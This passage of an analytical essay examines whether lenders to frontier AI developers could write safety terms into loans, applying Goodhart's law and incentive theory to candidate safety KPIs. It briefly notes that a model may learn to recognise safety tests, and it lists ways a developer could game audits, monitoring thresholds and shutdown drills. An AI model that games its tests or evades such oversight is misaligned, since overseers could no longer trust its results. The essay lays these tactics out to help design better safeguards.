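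Demand was strong, but in October DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, took the sharply higher interest rates as a sign of growing jitters about AI. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said that SpaceX's earlier unsecured bonds had fallen steeply in value and that some clients were sceptical of the new deal. 财联社 reports that the higher rates were meant to win over traditional investors.

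The largest class of the chip notes, about $25.2 billion, pays 8.259%, compared with an average of about 5.95% on American investment-grade bonds that day. The difference costs the borrower about $580 million a year. This extra interest compensates investors worried about AI for taking a risk, but it does not reduce the risk. The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere* notes that credit analysts now separate AI-linked debt from other debt. A premium on that whole category gives no developer a reason to be safer than its competitors.

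### Why they sometimes do

Lenders ask for rules when a higher interest rate would not solve their problem. Elon Musk wants to put data centers in orbit, and SpaceX's lenders worried that he might launch the chips that secure their debt. They could not reclaim chips in space if SpaceX defaulted (Morales, 2026, *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*). An earlier draft of the terms would have let lenders challenge a launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon's Genius Idea*. The final terms are not public, and the lease may not guarantee that the chips will stay on Earth.

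This is a useful precedent, even as a draft, because lenders to a frontier developer tried to restrict what it does with its technology, in a deal popular enough to grow by almost $4 billion. They could describe the event in a few words, anyone could verify it, and it would clearly cost them money. A safety term with those features would be easier to negotiate. For example, "No experimental model may run outside the monitored network" comes closer to having them than "the borrower shall maintain appropriate safeguards".

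Anthropic's lenders have obtained other protections, including Broadcom's backstop and Google's rent guarantees, and Volta's debt has a credit-rating provision. These terms all protect repayment. They show that lenders have bargaining power and use it to guard against the risks they think could cost them the most. So far, those risks do not seem to include unsafe models. Lenders who thought a safety failure could make a borrower default would have the same reason to ask for protection against it.

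### Who might ask first

The December 2026 search for safety-linked debt also found no lender that had publicly asked for it, though a lender could have asked privately and given up.

Anchor investors, who promise large sums before a deal is complete, are in the best position to request a safety clause because lawyers are still writing the contract. Investors who arrive on the day of a bond sale can usually only accept the terms or decline to buy. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) names BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts advised by the investment firm KKR as anchors of the SpaceX deal.

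A loan term on AI safety could copy policies that banks already have. Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework from 2003, banks require borrowers to manage the environmental and social harms of large projects, and write those duties into loan covenants. But JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America, all of which have helped to finance Anthropic or its suppliers, left the framework in 2024. They seem unlikely to volunteer for stricter rules on AI when they no longer promise to apply common environmental ones.

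Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds invest across the whole economy, so an AI disaster could reduce the value of thousands of their other investments. They might accept a slightly lower return on one bond to make such a disaster less likely. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, published expectations on responsible AI for the companies it invests in. These covered board accountability, transparency and risk management, but did not propose loan terms.

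Guarantors have a stronger financial motive than lenders to ask for safety evidence, because they may have to pay after a default but don't earn interest on the loan. Google and Broadcom could ask for this evidence before supporting another Anthropic deal, although both also do business with Anthropic. Meta itself guarantees part of the value of its Hyperion data center, so that deal has no outside guarantor.

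A government that lent to AI developers or guaranteed their debt would have the best reason to ask for a large safety term, because its citizens would bear the harm that private lenders can ignore. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. If a developer does ask for a guarantee, officials could demand audit access and a meaningful step-up before signing. They would have much less influence if the request came during a financial crisis, when refusing could put the developer's suppliers and lenders at risk too.

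## How payment distorts a measure, and how the candidates compare

A large safety term would give a developer a strong reason to improve the number in the contract as cheaply as possible, which may not involve making its models safer. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

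### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Each fits one of the candidate KPIs especially well.

- **Regressional (outside grades).** A grade is partly true safety and partly noise, such as a change of reviewers, so a lender that rewards high grades also rewards luck. If noise accounts for half the variance in grades, a developer that scores 0.60 points above the average is probably only about 0.30 points better than average.
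- **Extremal (test results).** A measure can work in the ordinary range and fail outside it, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm stronger than it was built for. A model that refuses 95% of harmful test requests may well be safer than one that refuses 80%. A model trained until it refuses 99.9% may just have learned to recognise the test.
- **Causal (safety research spending).** Managers who care about safety tend to spend more on it and also to release models more carefully. If a lender pays for the spending, the budget can rise without the managers becoming any more careful.
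- **Adversarial (incident counts).** The borrower has goals of its own and acts on the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer paid for a low incident count can stop looking for incidents.

These mechanisms overlap in a loan because a borrower can deliberately exploit the first three as well. Compliance with a safety framework is also vulnerable to adversarial gaming, because the borrower can rewrite the framework.

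Noise is the easiest of these problems to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian reasoning, which here means discounting a high grade before paying for it, as in the calculation above. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the measure works well until the developer pushes it to extreme values.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. AI safety plausibly falls under the strong form, because one hidden flaw could outweigh years of good scores.

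### Ten units of effort

An accurate measure can also do harm if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to stop teaching creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills in the test instead. When measured and unmeasured work compete for the same effort, a stronger reward for the measured work draws effort away from the unmeasured work.

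Their formula implies that a higher reward is worth paying only while

B₁ > d × B₂.

B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose a developer has ten units of safety effort to divide between passing audits and finding unknown risks. Safety is the product of the two, so audits are worthless if nobody looks for unknown risks, and the reverse. The developer values each point of safety at $250,000, but audit work is tedious and costs it an extra $1 million per unit. If it spends a units on audits and the loan pays r million dollars for each, its gain in millions is

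0.25 × a × (10 − a) − a + r × a.

This is highest when a = 3 + 2r.

| Reward per unit of audit work | Units on audits | Units on unknown risks | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| $0.5 million | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| $1 million | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $2 million | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| $3 million | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| $3.5 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate reward helps because the developer was neglecting its audits. At $2 million per unit, the developer is no safer than with no reward, and above that it is less safe. The lender would not notice, because it sees only the audit results, which improve in every row.

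An ordinary sustainability-linked loan would hardly affect this developer. If the loan offered $1 million a year in total, or $100,000 for each of the ten units, the developer would move a fifth of a unit to audits, and safety would rise from 21 to about 21.8.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to offer no reward, even when one task is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner should not pay a builder a bonus for finishing on time if the bonus would make the builder careless about details that are more important and harder to specify.

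The argument depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. A rich developer could hire more people, though it could not quickly double its number of experienced safety researchers. Some work also serves both purposes. For example, the detailed logs that an auditor wants also help researchers find unknown risks. In that case d is negative, and rewarding the measured work increases the unmeasured work too.

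### The borrower chooses the target

The developer knows better than its lenders which targets it will meet anyway. Under the LMA guidance, choosing a meaningful KPI and an ambitious target requires significant input from the borrower, because it understands its business best. That is sensible, but it lets the borrower propose a KPI it already expects to do well on.

Suppose that without any extra effort a developer has a 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% chance of meeting its targets on the five candidate KPIs, and it proposes the last one. On the $1 billion loan from the first section, with $500,000 to gain or lose each year, it would gain an average of $400,000 a year without changing anything it does. If it had to propose three KPIs and the parties picked one at random, it would propose the three it was most likely to meet, and its average gain would fall to $250,000 a year.

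Developers would probably choose different indicators. OpenAI might propose the time it takes to stop a job, and Anthropic might propose the access it gives to outside evaluators. Both could meet their targets every year, and lenders would learn nothing about which company was safer.

Banks select borrowers too. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) matched companies that took such loans with others in the same country, industry and year. The sustainability-linked borrowers defaulted less often, but they had looked safer three months before the loan, and this explained most of the difference. Similarly, a bank might report few accidents among its safety-linked borrowers because it lent only to careful developers.

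Bond issuers also seem to choose easy targets. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, used companies' past performance to estimate the chance that they would miss their targets. The average was between 14% and 39%, depending on the assumptions.

Some issuers of sustainability-linked bonds (SLBs) have missed their targets. The Italian energy company Enel did so in April 2024 and had to pay an extra 25 basis points on ten bonds, about €25 million a year. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that the first major round of tests disproves the belief that targets are easy, but issuers can miss easy targets too. Companies had issued 722 of these bonds by March 2024, and even a 14% chance of missing would produce about 100 misses.

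There is better evidence that the device can work. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) found that after issuing such a bond, companies cut their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that had not. This is a large difference, since the average rate of reduction was about 6%. The comparison cannot fully rule out that some issuers timed their bonds to coincide with cuts they had already planned. Lenders to AI developers also have no measure as well established as carbon intensity.

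A lender should be particularly careful when a weak borrower proposes an overall score. *Issuance and Design of Sustainability-Linked Loans* found that borrowers' ESG risk was associated with the use of aggregate scores instead of specific indicators such as emissions. An AI equivalent would be a developer with poor containment asking its lenders to use its total AI Safety Index score.

### The five candidates side by side

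The ratings below are rough judgements of an ordinary version of each measure, without special protections in the contract.

| Test | Framework compliance | Incident counts | Outside assessments | Safety research spending | Test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material and core | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Consistent with strategy | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Measurable by a consistent method | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
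| Externally verifiable | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Able to be benchmarked | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Within the borrower's influence | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Hard to game | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks | Years | Months | A quarter | Seconds to weeks |

- **Framework compliance** fits the strategy and is within the developer's influence because the developer wrote the promises, but it can rewrite them, they differ from other companies' promises, and many of them require judgement to check.
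- **Incident counts** concern the harm that matters most, but they lack a shared definition, outsiders see only what someone reports, and it takes years to separate a trend from luck.
- **Outside assessments** are independent, and an index allows some comparison, but methods and reviewers change between editions and a developer cannot be sure what will raise its grade.
- **Safety research spending** is under management's control and an accountant can check the total every quarter, but it measures only effort, relabelling is cheap, and no developer publishes a figure for comparison.
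- **Test results** are quick and repeatable, but two developers need the same test to be comparable, a developer can train towards a known test, and *Safetywashing* showed that some scores rise with general capability.

Adding up a candidate's ratings would be misleading, because a poor rating for resistance to gaming can make the good ones irrelevant once money depends on the measure. No candidate is rated good for resistance to gaming.

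*The Optimal Design of Green Debt* (Barbalau, 2025), a theoretical paper, concludes that paying for results is best when the borrower cannot manipulate them. When manipulation costs nothing, it is better to pay for carrying out a specific project. For an AI developer, such a project could be building a separate system for stopping experimental models. An inspector could confirm that the system exists and works more easily than confirm that a low incident count has not been manipulated.

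### Contract designs that reduce gaming

**Several KPIs.** Three KPIs are harder for a developer to game than one, if each requires a different trick. If the developer has an independent 50% chance of gaming each, it has a 12.5% chance of gaming all three. But Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that extra measures achieve little if the same trick works on all of them, as when pupils cheat in every subject. A developer that controls all the logs could falsify three KPIs as easily as one, so at least one should come from outside the company.

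More KPIs also mean more work and less attention to each. *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), a letter from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reports that borrowers have moved from many disconnected targets to two or three core ones.

A **compliance condition** in the contract withholds any discount until the developer has met a short list of basic duties, such as testing each model before release. This stops the developer from neglecting those duties to improve its KPI. One reason to include such a condition is Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that rules can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure.

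Minimum requirements tend to become targets. Manheim gives the example of a legal limit on airline crews' working hours. Airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. With a yearly condition, a developer that fails in February has also lost the discount and has no financial reason to work on its KPIs until the next year. Checking the condition every quarter would help.

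**Randomly timed audits** work well against a developer that behaves properly only when it expects an audit. If it switched on its safeguards only for the 30 days around a known annual audit, four audits on random days would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of all falling within that period. However, if the developer kept its safeguards on all year except for 30 days before a rushed release, the same four audits would have only a 29% chance of catching it. Continuous logs that the developer cannot edit would cover the time between audits.

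**Credit for reported incidents.** Waiving the charge for promptly reported incidents removes a reason to hide them, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for them. A bonus for each report would encourage staff to find, or even cause, trivial incidents to report.

**Lender consent to new definitions.** Requiring lenders' consent would stop a developer from making its target easier just by rewriting its framework. For KPIs that the parties agree after signing, the LMA recommends requiring every lender's consent, or a lower threshold where that is impractical. Requiring unanimity can also block useful changes. If each of 20 lenders independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, all 20 will agree only 36% of the time. Lenders that hope to work on the developer's next deal may also approve a weaker definition without much argument.

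**Weak incentives.** Small rewards reduce every distortion described here, because cheating earns less and developers have less reason to neglect unmeasured work. But they also reduce the benefit. Berrada and colleagues confirm in their model that a penalty changes nothing if it is too small relative to the cost of meeting the target.

The strength of an incentive should probably depend on what it rewards or penalizes. Discounts for meeting KPIs should be small and attached to improvements that cost little. The penalty for lying to an auditor can be large, because honesty takes hardly any effort away from other safety work.

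Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first doesn't distract the second. A developer could have one team prepare for audits and another, on fixed pay, look for unknown risks. Managers could still move staff or computing power from the second team to the first.

### An illustrative loan and how to game it

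The terms below combine these designs in a $1 billion loan.

| Term | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Every quarter, an auditor chosen by the lenders confirms full access, testing before each release and the required safeguards at release | No discount for that quarter if any item fails |
| The developer keeps 30 researchers on unknown risks, whose findings no KPI measures | Part of the same condition |
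| No more than one failure in 300 unannounced shutdown drills a year | Discount of 5 basis points, or $500,000 |
| The newest model fails at least a quarter less often on new, sealed misuse tests than the model from the signing date | Discount of 5 basis points, or $500,000 |
| The developer reports a containment failure within 72 hours of the first serious alert | No charge |
| The developer conceals a containment failure | Step-up of 250 basis points for a year, or $25 million |
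| The developer wants to change a definition | An independent reviewer and lenders holding two-thirds of the loan must agree |

A determined developer could meet all of these terms while taking more risk. It might keep its most dangerous model for internal use and let thousands of employees use it. The release checks would never apply to it, and the "newest model" in the misuse tests could be an older and safer product. The developer could also move its riskiest experiments to a joint venture that is not part of the borrower. All 300 shutdown drills might still succeed, because they would run on the borrower's own computers.

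The developer could also make its monitoring less sensitive, so that fewer events set off a serious alert and start a reporting deadline. Nobody would have to conceal anything. It could fill the 30 research posts with inexperienced people who have access only to old models. If an auditor began to suspect concealment, the developer could repay the loan early with money from another lender and avoid the $25 million.

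The lenders could close each of these loopholes. The contract could treat a model as released once anyone outside the team that trained it can use it, and could cover joint ventures. It could also fix the alert settings, set minimum access for the researchers, and make the concealment charge payable even after early repayment. But each addition would give the parties new wording to argue about, and the developer's engineers would understand the systems better than the lenders' lawyers.

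Manheim recommends trying to game a measure before adopting it. The lenders could give the draft contract to a few people who have worked at frontier developers and pay them for each way they find to collect the discount without improving safety. This would cost little compared with a $1 billion loan, but it would miss tricks that people think of only after the contract is signed.

### Whether a poor KPI is worse than none

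A poor KPI can waste a discount and also give false assurance of safety. A customer or regulator who hears that a developer met its "safety-linked" targets may check less carefully, and the developer's own managers may come to believe the result.

Companies seem to value the label itself. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that sustainability-linked loans cost borrowers up to 18 basis points more than similar conventional loans, mainly because of fees. At the upper figure, a borrower would pay an extra $1.8 million a year on $1 billion, more than an ordinary discount would save.

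The same study divided the loans by how much the public could find out about them. For about 37%, the borrower had not published measurable KPIs or how those KPIs affected the loan's terms. These borrowers had good ESG scores before the loan, but their scores fell significantly afterwards. They were also less likely to draw on their credit lines, so the sustainability terms often had no effect on what they paid. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greenwashing, in which borrowers take on the sustainability label instead of making the effort to improve.

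Defenders of weak KPIs reply that even an easy target forces some disclosure. The developer has to define a measure, record a baseline and let an outsider check the result, and the lenders can ask for a harder target next time. In the study, borrowers that published their terms kept their good scores but did not improve them. However, companies with nothing to hide may have been more willing to publish, so the study cannot show that disclosure was the reason they kept their scores.

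The public may also become more sceptical with experience. Du and colleagues found that banks that made sustainability-linked loans early attracted deposits, while banks that made them later lost deposits as concern about greenwashing grew. An empty safety label might therefore mislead people only for a while, but it could then also discredit developers whose debt has better safety terms.

The reply is convincing only if the disclosure reaches the people who might rely on the label. Under the LMA principles, a borrower can give its results to the lenders alone while announcing publicly that the loan is sustainability-linked. A loan should therefore be called safety-linked only if the developer publishes the KPI, the target, the result and the money at stake. If some of this must stay secret, such as the details of a security test, the lenders can keep the safety term and drop the label. They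 would still get the information, and nobody else would take the loan as evidence that the developer is safe.
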